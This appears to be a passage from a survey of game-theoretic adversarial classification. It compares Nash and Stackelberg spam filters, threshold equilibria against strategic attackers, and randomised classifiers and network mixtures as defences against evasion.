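Some results changed between publications. Ordinary logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine 44 times and lost 6 times in the 2011 paper, but won only twice and lost 40 times in the 2012 paper. This reversal probably reflects differences in tuning or in the emails drawn. The worst-case Stackelberg filter beat Teo and colleagues' classifier 10 times and lost 39 times in 2011, but won 36 times and lost 24 times in the dissertation. Teo and colleagues' classifier was designed for attackers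 who scale word counts in the 2011 paper and for attackers who delete words in the dissertation, which may explain part of the change. The Nash and logistic Stackelberg filters beat the ordinary classifiers in every version of the experiment, so that finding is more reliable than the ranking of the other methods.

On TREC 2007, all methods performed similarly, though some of the game-based filters did slightly better. The collection covers only about three months, and Brückner and colleagues believe that its training and test mail follow nearly the same distribution. The similar results fit the idea that game-based filters help when mail changes, but they do not show what kind of change the filters help with.

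### Larger training sets and longer run times

The advantage shrinks as the training set grows. Brückner and colleagues trained their filters on 50 to 3,200 of the provider's emails and found the largest advantage for small and medium samples. Brückner and Scheffer saw the same pattern with the Stackelberg filters.

This counts against the claim that the filters succeed by anticipating spammers. Adding old emails gives no information about how spammers will react to a new filter, so an advantage from foreseeing that reaction should persist. The shrinking gap suggests that the game helps partly by reducing overfitting, which is a serious danger with 400 emails and several hundred thousand distinct words. Globerson and Roweis suspected a similar effect when their deletion-proof classifier did better even though nobody had deleted anything. Alternatively, the gap may shrink because a larger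 sample contains more kinds of spam, which makes an ordinary filter robust too.

These filters take more computation than ordinary training, up to 150 times as much for the Nash line search, and the gap widens as the sample grows. The linear Stackelberg filter needs the least computation of the game-based methods. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails and that not all of his methods work directly at that scale. With so much data, the remaining benefit might also be small.

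### How much the modelled senders rewrite

Brückner and colleagues counted the words that the data generator adds and deletes on average in equilibrium, in spam and in legitimate mail.

| Collection | Nash logistic regression: spam | Nash logistic regression: legitimate | Nash support vector machine: spam | Nash support vector machine: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 53.7 | 1.7 | 41.7 | 0.9 |
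| Mailing lists | 19.5 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| Private | 35.5 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 0.2 |
| TREC 2007 | 26.4 | 0.4 | 19.5 | 0.3 |

These totals include fractions of words, which the model allows. The low figures for legitimate mail fit the researchers' expectation that honest senders, except perhaps those of newsletters, rarely write with filters in mind. But this is weak evidence for the model, because its cost function already gives senders little reason to rewrite an email that the filter accepts.

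The amount of rewriting that Nash logistic regression predicts helps explain the break-even points, because a defender who prepares for a larger attack loses more accuracy if no attack comes. Without an attack, the model loses the most accuracy on the provider's mail, where it predicts changes of about 54 words per spam, and the second most on the private mail, where it predicts about 36. On the other two collections, it predicts fewer changes and loses almost no accuracy.

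### The strength of the attack is hard to estimate

The defender therefore needs a good value for ρ_G, which sets the data generator's penalty for rewriting emails. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from recent mail. They trained on emails from the oldest 2,000 in a collection, tuned the parameters on 400 emails from the next 2,000, and kept the rest for testing. They hoped spammers would already have changed their emails somewhat between the two batches.

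The attempt to estimate ρ_G from the second batch failed because changing it had almost no effect on the F-measure there, although the parameters mattered much more on the test mail. The defender's own parameter, ρ_D, was easier to estimate because, for any fixed ρ_G, the value that worked best on the second batch was close to the best value for the test mail.

The short time between batches may be one reason. If the provider's mail arrived at a steady rate, 2,000 emails cover less than two weeks of the almost three years in the collection. That gives spammers little time to change their templates. A provider with old archives could leave a longer gap, but it would have to separate the spammers' reactions from other changes during that time.

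For the remaining experiments, the researchers set ρ_G to 8 for Nash logistic regression and to 2 for the Nash support vector machine on all four collections, because these values generally did best on the second batch across many values of ρ_D. The simulated spammer used the same values, so in the four-way comparison the defender knew the spammer's ρ_G, which it could not have learned from its own mail.

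Brückner and Scheffer instead used cross-validation within the 400 training emails, so each part of the sample was used once as test data. Because all the parts come from the same period, this can show which filter generalises best to similar mail, but not how much senders will change their emails to evade it.

### Change over time is not the same as evasion

Spam changes for many reasons. Brückner gives the example of a filter trained on advertisements for watches that later receives advertisements for drugs. A spammer who switches products has not disguised anything, but an ordinary filter may still miss the new emails.

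Brückner encountered this problem when he tested a different method, for a defender who sees new, unlabelled mail before choosing a filter. The method gives more weight to old emails that resemble the new ones. It helped only on the mailing lists, although it had improved predictions in other fields. He suspects that many new campaigns resemble nothing in the old mail, so no choice of weights can represent them.

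The game does not model such a change either. In the model, the spammer shifts each email directly against the filter's weights, while a new product can change the wording in any direction. If the game-based filters still do better on this mail, it may be because they spread their weights more evenly across words rather than relying heavily on a few.

They may also have benefited from a change in the proportion of spam, which makes up half of the training samples but about 70% of the later mail. Suppose a stricter filter catches 2 more of every 100 spam emails but wrongly blocks 3 more of every 100 legitimate ones. On 200 emails, it makes one more error if half are spam, but one fewer if 140 are. A filter built for spam that looks more harmless than it does now will tend to be strict, so it would gain from the higher proportion of spam even if no spammer adapted. The experiments did not include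 an ordinary classifier with a lower threshold, which could have tested this explanation.

Even if researchers could perfectly separate drift from attack in these collections, these tests could not measure how a filter changes what spammers write. The later spam would have been the same whichever classifier the researchers trained. The near tie between the Nash and Stackelberg filters therefore does not show which would do better after deployment.

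### Later tests by other researchers

Later work has extended the models to new data, but it tests new classifiers rather than repeating the original experiments. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) lets both players of the simultaneous-move game randomise their moves and tests the resulting classifiers on spam, malware in PDF files and handwritten digits.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) returns to the game in which the defender moves first, and applies it to spam and fake reviews. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over words and generates new messages from it, instead of altering existing emails with a penalty for each change. The defender trains on these messages together with the old data. If several responses are equally good for the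 attacker, the defender prepares for the one that is worst for itself.

Benfield and colleagues report that their model predicts future data significantly more accurately than the 2011 Stackelberg model, and conclude that its weaker assumptions make it more realistic. This counts against the 2011 model's assumptions about how spammers rewrite emails, but not against having the defender commit first, which both models do. The new model changes the attacker's costs, the attacker's possible actions and the defender's training data, so the comparison does not show which change matters most.

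When several responses are equally good for the attacker, a defender can assume the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender or the one that is best. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares these two assumptions, and the defender who assumed the worst classified spam better. The choice of assumption makes no difference in the 2011 game.

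Their spam experiments train a filter on one collection of messages and test it on another. An earlier version of the paper, *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025), lists four collections, ranging from the 2,893 messages of Ling-Spam, which Dalvi and colleagues had used in 2004, to 75,419 from TREC 2007. This test shows whether a filter can cope with a change of source. It does not isolate evasion either, because the spammers in one collection were not responding to a filter trained on another.

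## What happens when the defender may choose any classifier at all?

A Nash equilibrium between a linear spam filter and email senders means only that no other *linear* filter would do better. Brückner and Scheffer's defender chooses only the filter's weights, so it cannot choose a nonlinear rule, even if that rule would catch more spam.

Suppose that scam emails differ only in how much money they demand. A demand for €50 is hardly worth the scammer's time and nobody pays €50,000, so most scammers ask for about €500. A linear filter that uses the amount can flag all demands above some limit or all demands below one, but it cannot flag only those in the middle. The defender could add a feature that marks medium-sized demands, but would have to know in advance that the filter needs it.

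The linear family also helps explain why the equilibria in Brückner and colleagues' theorem involve no randomness. The existence proof relies on the fact that the point halfway between two weight vectors is another weight vector. A yes-or-no rule must either flag an email (classify it as an attack) or accept it, and the only halfway point between the two is to flag it half the time. A defender who may use any such rule therefore usually has to randomise to reach an equilibrium.

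In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender choose any classifier. They found that the defender can do no better in equilibrium than to rank inputs by their value to an attacker, draw a threshold at random, and flag every input at or above it.

### Both players' payoffs

In this model, a sender is an attacker with probability *p* and a normal user otherwise. Each sender produces an input *v* from a finite set. Normal users produce *v* with a known probability P_N(v) and don't react to the classifier. Attackers may pick any input, whereas Brückner and Scheffer's data generator must start from an existing email.

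An attacker who sends *v* receives

U_A = R(v) if the classifier accepts *v*, and R(v) − c_d if it flags *v*.

R(v) is the reward from the attack and c_d is the cost of detection. The model needs no separate transformation cost, because a toned-down attack simply has a lower reward. The defender receives

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F,

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm and *F* is the share of normal inputs that the classifier flags. The factor (1 − p)/p appears because Dritsoula and colleagues divide the defender's whole payoff by *p*, which doesn't affect its choices.

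In the game, attackers keep the reward even if the defender catches them. This assumption fits a malicious app that has already earned money by the time the app store removes it. The cost of detection is then the income the app would have earned later. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not fit a filter that blocks spam before delivery, since a spammer gains nothing from an email that nobody sees.

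### An example with two attacks

In this invented example, the attacker gains 4 from attack A or 1 from attack B, and loses 5 if caught. The defender loses what the attacker gains. False alarms add 1.2 to the defender's loss if it flags inputs that look like A, and 4.8 if it flags inputs that look like B. These false-alarm losses would arise if 20% of senders were attackers, each false alarm meant a loss of 1.5, and a fifth of normal inputs looked like A and the rest like B.

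| | Flag nothing | Flag A only | Flag B only | Flag both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker plays A** | attacker +4, defender −4 | attacker −1, defender −0.2 | attacker +4, defender −8.8 | attacker −1, defender −5 |
| **Attacker plays B** | attacker +1, defender −1 | attacker +1, defender −2.2 | attacker −4, defender −0.8 | attacker −4, defender −2 |

No fixed rule is stable. If the defender flags nothing, attackers play A, and the defender would do better to flag A. If it flags only A, attackers switch to B. Flagging B then saves 5 and costs 4.8, so the defender switches to flagging only B, and attackers go back to A. If it flags both, attackers play A, and the defender would do better to stop flagging B.

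In equilibrium, attackers play A 24% of the time. Let *a* be the probability of A. Flagging A saves the defender 5a on average but adds 1.2 in losses from false alarms. The defender is willing to randomise only if the savings equal the added losses, which gives a = 1.2/5 = 0.24.

The other 76% of attacks are B. Flagging B would reduce the defender's loss by 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 but add 4.8 to it, so the defender never flags B. An attacker who plays B therefore earns 1. If the defender flags A with probability *f*, an attacker who plays A earns 4 − 5*f* on average. Attackers use both attacks only if they earn the same from each, so 4 − 5*f* = 1 and *f* = 0.6. The defender then loses 1 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.72 on average.

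The defender can't randomise on both inputs, because it would have to be indifferent about flagging each one. Attackers would then have to play A 24% of the time and B 96% of the time, which is impossible because the total is 120%.

As in the intrusion game, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. If A were worth 4.5 to attackers instead of 4, the defender would flag it 70% of the time, but attackers would still play it 24% of the time. If false alarms from flagging A reduced the defender's payoff by 2 instead of 1.2, attackers would play A 40% of the time, but the defender would still flag it 60% of the time.

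### From all classifiers to a few thresholds

With *n* possible inputs there are 2 to the power of *n* classifiers, because each input can be flagged or accepted independently of the others. Dalvi and colleagues regarded this number as an obstacle to finding equilibria. Dritsoula and colleagues show that *n* + 1 classifiers are enough. For ten yes-or-no features, that means 1,025 classifiers instead of 2 to the power of 1,024. Their argument has four steps:

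1. Let π(v) be the probability that the defender's randomly drawn classifier flags *v*. Both players' average payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through π.
2. The defender can achieve any π with a few nested classifiers. It sorts the inputs by π(v) and uses the classifier that flags everything with a probability equal to the lowest π. The classifier that flags everything except the lowest input gets the difference between the lowest and second-lowest values, and so on. Any remaining probability goes to the classifier that flags nothing.
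3. In equilibrium, inputs with a higher reward have at least as high a π. Flagging an input that attackers never use only causes false alarms, so the defender doesn't flag it. If attackers use two inputs, both must pay the same after the expected cost of detection, so the input with the higher reward must have the higher π.
4. Sorting by π therefore gives the same order as sorting by reward. Each nested classifier in step 2 flags exactly those inputs whose reward reaches some threshold.

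In the two-attack example, three of the four classifiers are thresholds on the reward: flag both, flag A only, and flag nothing. The fourth, flag only B, is not a threshold rule, and the equilibrium doesn't use it.

The theorem is that every Nash equilibrium of the full game has a counterpart in the game with only threshold classifiers, where attackers use the same strategy and both sides get the same payoffs. The detection probabilities also match for every input that normal users sometimes send. They may differ for other inputs, because flagging something that no normal user sends causes no false alarms. The full game may also have equilibria with other classifiers, but these don't give the defender a higher payoff than their threshold counterparts.

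An equilibrium of the threshold game is not always an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose attack A comes in two equally rewarding versions, A1 and A2, and normal users send both equally often. A threshold rule must treat them alike, so attackers could use A1 alone in an equilibrium of the threshold game. But a defender who can choose any classifier would then flag A1 and accept A2. In an equilibrium of the full game, attackers must therefore use both versions equally.

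### The form of the equilibria

To compute the equilibria, Dritsoula and colleagues merge all inputs that have the same reward and number the rewards from lowest to highest, r_1 to r_m. They assume that normal users produce every reward level at least occasionally. Let β_i be the probability that the defender draws the threshold r_i, and α_i the probability that an attacker chooses an attack worth r_i. In every equilibrium there is a starting level *k* below which attackers do nothing and the defender sets no threshold. Above it,

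β_i = (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d for *i* from k + 1 to *m*, and

α_i = ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · P_N(r_i) for *i* from k + 1 to m − 1.

Each threshold's probability is proportional to the step up in reward at that point. Attackers use a scaled-up copy of the distribution of normal behaviour over the most rewarding inputs. In each distribution, the probabilities at the ends of the range bring the total to 1. In the two-attack example, *k* is 1, the threshold at 4 gets probability (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and flagging nothing gets the remaining 0.4.

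Since the formulas fix the middle of each strategy, the algorithm only has to find the starting level and the ends:

1. For each possible *k*, give the thresholds above r_k their probabilities from the formula.
2. Put the remaining probability either on the threshold r_k or on flagging nothing. This gives two candidate strategies for each *k*.
3. Work out the defender's payoff from each candidate when attackers choose their best attack, and keep the candidate with the highest payoff.
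4. If several candidates tie, any mixture of them is an equilibrium strategy as well.
5. Calculate the attackers' probabilities from the formula and adjust the ends.

The example has four candidate classifiers. The defender's loss is 1.72 if it flags A 60% of the time and never flags B. If it always flags A, its loss is 2.12 when it also flags B 40% of the time and 2.20 when it never flags B. If it flags nothing, its loss is 4.

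In Dritsoula and colleagues' main numerical example, a user can access a target up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. Attackers make up 20% of users. Normal users access the target 20 times on average, while the formulas imply that attackers access it at least 23 times. The defender never flags a user with 23 accesses, and each further access adds 1/120 to the probability of detection.

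The defender therefore flags a user with 100 accesses only 64% of the time, although normal users almost never make that many. Dritsoula and colleagues call this kind of leniency "somewhat counter-intuitive". It makes sense because flagging 64% of the time is just enough to leave an attacker no better off with 100 accesses than with 23, and in equilibrium attackers rarely make 100 either.

In another experiment, the defender classifies users by how often they access a valuable server and can add a second feature, how conspicuously they scan the rest of the network. The second feature helps most while attackers don't know the classifier uses it. If attackers know about both features, adding the second lowers the defender's equilibrium loss from 5.46 to 5.17, as calculated from the experiment's parameters.

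### Why the worst case is not too pessimistic here

The algorithm works because the game is almost zero-sum. The only part of the defender's payoff that doesn't mirror the attacker's is the penalty for false alarms, which the attacker can't influence. Adding that penalty to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing what the attacker does. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore also its minimax strategy. In the two-attack example, a defender using this strategy loses at most 1.72 on average, whatever the attacker does.

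Brückner and Scheffer's objection to minimax does not apply here because attackers cannot alter normal inputs, so the worst attack for the defender is also the one that benefits attackers most. The defender also gets a guarantee that Brückner and Scheffer's Nash defender lacks.

The order of moves also matters less. A defender who announces its probabilities in advance, but not which classifier it will draw, does no worse than one who keeps the probabilities secret. If the defender had to announce a single fixed rule, its best choice in the example would be to flag only A, which has a cost of 2.2.

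The guarantee requires the harm from an attack to equal the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues note that if the two differ, the equilibrium strategies stay the same but the defender's payoff changes. Suppose attack A does 10 units of damage but is still worth only 4 to the attacker. The defender loses 3.16 on average in equilibrium. Attackers who always played A would earn the same as in equilibrium, but they would raise the defender's loss to 7.72.

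### Attacker's reward or likelihood ratio?

A statistician would approach the problem differently, by asking how much more often attackers send an input than normal users do. This is the likelihood ratio. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, restate the classical result that if both distributions are fixed, the best test flags an input when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. With Dritsoula and colleagues' payoffs, the test is to flag *v* if

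α(v)/P_N(v) > ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d),

where α(v) is the probability that an attacker sends *v*. In the two-attack example, the right-hand side is 1.2.

The difficulty is that α(v) changes with the classifier. Before the defender has a classifier, every attacker plays A. The likelihood ratio of A is 1/0.2 = 5, so the test flags A and accepts B. Attackers then move to B, whose ratio becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25. When the defender refits the test to the new attacks, the test flags B and accepts A, so attackers switch back to A.

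In equilibrium, the ratio for A is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2, exactly at the threshold, so the test does not determine how often the defender should flag A. The same is true of every input that the defender flags only some of the time, because the defender would always flag an input with a higher ratio and never flag one with a lower ratio. Attackers make the ratio the same for all these inputs by copying normal behaviour, so it no longer helps the defender choose between them.

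The attacker's reward settles how often to flag each one. If *G* is the attackers' equilibrium payoff, every attack they use must pay *G*, so the defender flags it with probability

π(v) = (R(v) − G)/c_d.

The likelihood ratio still matters, because the equilibrium strategy must be consistent with the test. In the example, B has a ratio of 0.95, and the defender always accepts B. Normal behaviour also affects *G*, and through it the reward level at which the defender starts flagging.

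Likelihood ratio tests can again be the defender's best choice when attackers have less control over the data. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, the defender may use any rule, but attackers choose only a probability distribution, from which *n* data points are then drawn at random. Someone tampering with an image, for instance, can choose a method but not the exact noise it leaves. Attackers then can't adjust the ratio separately for each input, and Yasodharan and Loiseau find equilibria in which the defender uses certain likelihood ratio tests. Attackers also incur a penalty that depends on the distribution they choose. If one distribution has the smallest penalty and is sufficiently different from normal behaviour, the defender's errors shrink exponentially as *n* grows, at the same rate as if attackers always used that distribution.

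### Different kinds of attacker

Dritsoula and colleagues' method requires that there be only one type of attacker and that the attacker lose the same amount whenever an attack is detected. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, removed both restrictions. Their defender knows which types of attacker exist and what each wants, but not which type it is facing. An attacker of type *i* gains U_i(v) if the attack succeeds and loses D_i(v) if the defender detects it, and both can vary freely between inputs. The model therefore covers spammers who earn nothing from a message that the filter blocks.

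The defender now chooses one number for each type, G_i, which is the most that an attacker of that type may gain on average. The lowest detection probability that enforces these limits is

π(v) = the largest of 0 and (U_i(v) − G_i)/(U_i(v) + D_i(v)) over all types *i*.

Lower limits reduce the damage from attacks but increase false alarms, so the defender chooses the limits that minimize the total loss. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that these limits give a minimax strategy, however many inputs are possible. The defender draws a number *t* between 0 and 1 uniformly at random and flags every input v whose detection probability π(v) is at least *t*. The resulting classifiers still use thresholds, but on the detection probability rather than on the reward.

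The two-attack example has one type, so it has one limit, *G*. Each unit that *G* is lowered from 4 towards 1 saves the defender 1 and adds 0.24 in false alarms, because the defender has to flag A more often. Below 1, the defender would have to flag B too, and each unit would add 1.20 in false alarms, more than the 1 it saves. The best limit is therefore 1, which again means flagging A 60% of the time.

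Attackers of different types affect each other even though they never interact. Roussillon and Loiseau simulated two types that prefer opposite ends of a scale. When one type became rarer, it could use more rewarding attacks, because the defender had less reason to accept false alarms for the sake of stopping that type.

They also applied the method to 284,807 card payments from September 2013, using only the amount as a feature and replacing the real frauds with a simulated fraudster. The fraudster gains the full amount if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank flags it, so the bank flags a payment of *x* euros with probability 1 − G/x if *x* is above *G*, and never otherwise. Here *G* is the most the fraudster can gain per attempt on average. When blocking a legitimate payment cost 0.6% of its value, the bank flagged payments of €700 about 90% of the time, so *G* was about €70.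 At 7.4%, it flagged them about 10% of the time, so *G* was about €630.

### Learning the limits from data

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both players know how often normal users send each possible input. Estimating these frequencies is feasible with a few features, but 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million possible inputs, most of which may never occur in the data.

Roussillon and Loiseau avoid estimating these frequencies by replacing the averages in the defender's cost with averages over a labelled sample. They then find the best limits with a linear programme whose size depends on the sample, not on the number of possible inputs. As the sample grows, the probability that the result is not exactly optimal falls exponentially, although the rate can be arbitrarily slow in unfavourable cases. In a simulated fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, 5,000 examples were enough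 to bring the defender's cost close to the optimum on average, but in most settings training found the exact optimum only about a fifth of the time.

The defender can also adjust the limits while the classifier is running. It lowers a type's limit slightly after each attack by that type and raises the limits again after false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender's Stackelberg regret then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs the defender has processed, however many different inputs are possible. Their method requires the defender to find out afterwards whether each input was an attack and, if so, from which type, even if it accepted the input.

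### What the defender gains and gives up

Because the defender may choose any classifier, the equilibrium does not result from limiting the defender's options, and no classifier of any shape would give the defender a better guarantee. In Brückner and colleagues' game, by contrast, a non-linear filter might do better against the equilibrium attack. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that any classifier with a fixed shape, such as the straight boundary of logistic regression, is suboptimal if the attacker's reward does not have that shape.

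Linear classifiers are sometimes enough, though. If there is one type of attacker and its gains and losses are linear in the features, Roussillon and Loiseau's threshold classifiers are linear. Their weights reflect how much each feature is worth to the attacker, while the weights of a filter trained on past mail separate spam from legitimate messages.

Strategic attackers can even make learning easier. Roussillon and Loiseau measure the difficulty of learning by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Their threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold flags the lower-ranked of two inputs while accepting the higher-ranked one. If attackers did not react to the classifier, the best rule could be any function of the input and would take far more data to learn.

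But learning is easier partly because the defender must already know what attackers want. Roussillon and Loiseau's training method uses the attacks in the sample only to estimate how common each type is. The content of those attacks doesn't affect the classifier, so the defender's knowledge of what attacks look like has to come entirely from the payoff functions.

The payment amount is a reasonable measure of the reward for card fraud, but for email someone would have to specify how much each possible message is worth to a spammer, across several hundred thousand distinct words. Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance describes the spammer's interests more crudely, but a computer can calculate it for any pair of emails, and the filter learns the rest from labelled mail.

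The evidence is also weaker than for Brückner and Scheffer's filters. Both Dritsoula and colleagues and Roussillon and Loiseau tested their classifiers only on simulated attackers who behave as the model assumes. Neither paper compares its classifier with a Nash or Stackelberg filter on the same data, so it is unclear whether a defender with a wider choice of classifiers would catch more real attacks.

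## Should the defender randomise?

A defender can do better with a randomly drawn blocking threshold than with any fixed one, provided that evasion has some drawback for the attacker and the attacker cannot keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The case for randomising is much weaker if the attacker can change inputs without any drawback up to some limit.

### A threshold that spammers cannot know

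In the threshold example, the best fixed threshold is 8, with an error of 10%, and no fixed threshold is part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that the defender draws a new threshold at random for each email, and spammers know the probabilities but not which threshold was drawn.

In equilibrium, the threshold is 10 with probability 2/7 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 60/7 (about 8.57) and 10. Within that range, lowering a spam email's score by one unit raises its chance of delivery by ½. Since delivery is worth 2, this gains the spammer 1, which equals the cost of the change. Spammers therefore do equally well at any score in that range. They don't modify spam that scores more than 4/7 above 10, because getting it below 10 would cost more than 4/7, and a 2/7 chance of delivery is worth only 4/7.

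Spammers therefore disguise a seventh of their spam, or 1/14 of all mail. They spread it evenly over the range, so lowering the threshold blocks equal extra amounts of spam and legitimate mail, and the defender also has no reason to prefer one threshold in the range over another. A threshold of 10 blocks no legitimate mail and lets in all the disguised spam, so the error is 1/14, about 7.1%, as it is for every other threshold in the range.

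### Announcing the odds

The defender can do better still by committing publicly to the odds while keeping each draw secret. Suppose it draws the threshold uniformly at random between 8 and 10. A spammer who lowers an email's score from 10 to 9 gets it delivered half the time, for an expected gain of 1, but lowering the score also costs 1. Spam that starts with a higher score costs more to disguise. No attack brings a net gain, so the only errors are false positives. The threshold averages 9, so these errors affect 5% of all mail on average.

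A fixed threshold of 8 deters the same spam as the random threshold but blocks twice as much legitimate mail. The random threshold deters spam because a spammer who can't see it must either get the email's score down to 8 or risk wasting effort on a disguise that fails. It blocks less legitimate mail because a legitimate email that scores 9 still gets through half the time.

The defender can reduce its error by tolerating a few attacks. If it never uses a threshold above 10, its best strategy is to choose 10 with probability 1/6 and otherwise draw uniformly between 8⅓ and 10, which gives an error of about 4.2%. Allowing thresholds above 10 reduces the error further, even though they let in undisguised spam. If the defender draws uniformly between about 8.57 and 10.57, spam just above 10 sometimes gets through undisguised, and a disguise would improve its chances too little to leave the spammer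 better off.

| Threshold | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam let through | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed at 8** | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 2.6% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| **Announced, even from 8 to 10** | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| **Announced, best without thresholds above 10** | 3.5% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| **Announced, even from 8.57 to 10.57** | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all mail, rounded separately. In the last three rows, some spammers are indifferent between several actions, and the figures assume they choose the smallest change. The defender can make them strictly prefer the smallest change by drawing from a very slightly wider range.

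### Random weights in a smooth game

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Samuel Rota Bulò, Battista Biggio and colleagues, adds randomness to Brückner and colleagues' simultaneous-move game. The defender chooses the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each weight of a support vector machine, then draws the weights from these distributions. The data generator does the same for each feature of each email. Both players minimise their average loss, and a version of extragradient descent finds an equilibrium.

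But neither player wants to randomise in this game. Both cost functions are convex, so the average cost of a random action is at least as high as the cost of the average action, and this average grows with the spread. Each player therefore chooses the smallest spread allowed. In the experiments, the smallest standard deviation was 0.001 for a weight and about 0.03 for an email feature between 0 and 1, so the filter is nearly fixed. The threshold example is different because an error count is not convex.

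For the spam test, Rota Bulò and colleagues trained on 1,000 emails from TREC 2007, described each email using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and measured how much spam each filter caught when it blocked 1% of legitimate mail. A simulated attacker who knew the filter then changed the most heavily weighted words. For the PDF test, they used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files described by 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing one might break the malware.

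In both tests, the new filter and the worst-case classifier of Globerson, Teo and colleagues held up better under attack than the ordinary support vector machine and the Nash version. But on PDFs, these two caught slightly less malware when nobody attacked. On handwritten digits, the new filter did about as well as the Nash version at telling 1 from 3, and as the worst-case classifier at telling 6 from 7.

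These results are weak evidence for randomising. The attacker knew the filter, so the test could not show any benefit from keeping the attacker unsure of it. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the advantage on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. Their game also caps each average weight, which alone would make the weights more even. They leave open how much of the improvement comes from the probability distributions.

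### Learning first, randomising afterwards

The defender can also train the classifier in the ordinary way and randomise only its threshold. The standard method picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each error and the frequency of attacks. Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, argue that this is optimal only if no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. Using the error rates of a network intrusion detector, they found that randomising over several thresholds forces attackers to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost. This holds in both the Nash and the Stackelberg equilibrium, as in the spam example.

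Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, use learning only to infer what attackers would prefer to do. They then choose the probability that the defender acts on each possible input, rather than relying on a single score. This second step can account for limits such as the number of alerts a security team can investigate. Choosing the probabilities is a linear programme, but it is intractably large because there are so many possible inputs.

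They make the programme manageable in two ways. First, they write the decision rule as a combination of a few parities, functions that depend only on whether an input has an odd or even number of certain features. Second, they solve the programme with only some of its constraints, compute the attacker's best response to the solution, add the constraint that this response violates, and repeat. Dritsoula and colleagues avoid the problem by showing that the defender only needs to randomise over a few thresholds on the attacker's reward.

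### Mixtures of neural networks

Research on randomised classifiers has since largely moved to neural networks that recognise images. An attacker can make such a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that a simulated attacker has altered. A mixture is a set of networks from which the defender draws one at random for each image.

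Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study an attacker who may move each input only a short distance and incurs a penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The attacker moves only the inputs that can cross the classifier's boundary. The defender would then relabel the region where those inputs land, so the attack would no longer be optimal.

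They also prove that for any fixed classifier h₁, some mixture does better. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. Suppose the attacker gains 1 by fooling the defender and loses λ by altering an input. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, so it isn't worth making if α is greater than 1 − λ. Attacks that fool only h₁ now succeed with probability α instead of always, so the mixture weakens the old attacks without encouraging new ones.

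Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network adversarially, trained the second on images altered to fool the first, and used the second 20% of the time. The mixture classified 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone. Under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the mixture scored 55% and the single network 42%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mixture scored 40% under attack and the single network 26%.

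The test doesn't match the theorem exactly, because this attacker faced no penalty for altering an image within the limit. Under a second attack, designed to keep its changes small, the mixture scored 53% and the single network 35% on CIFAR-10 at the largest limit. At the smallest limit, both scored 60%.

A mixture also has an advantage over the common practice of averaging several networks' outputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a mixture's error under attack is never higher than that of its worst member, because its error rate on any altered input is a weighted average of its members' error rates. They also construct two linear classifiers whose averaged outputs are easier to fool than either classifier alone, so averaging outputs carries no such guarantee.

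### When a fixed classifier does as well

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the penalty and let the attacker move any input within a limit. The game is zero-sum, and they prove it always has at least an approximate equilibrium if both sides may randomise. The lowest error a randomised classifier can guarantee then equals the highest error an attacker can force without seeing the classifier.

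Their example has inputs on a line. Half lie at 0 and are labelled −1, and the rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and are labelled +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier gives the label +1 to everything below −½, and another gives it to everything above ½. Each is wrong on a quarter of the inputs when nobody attacks and on all of them under attack. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two, the attacker succeeds on inputs at 0 only half the time, because moving an input left fools one classifier and moving it right fools the other. The error rate under attack falls to ¾.

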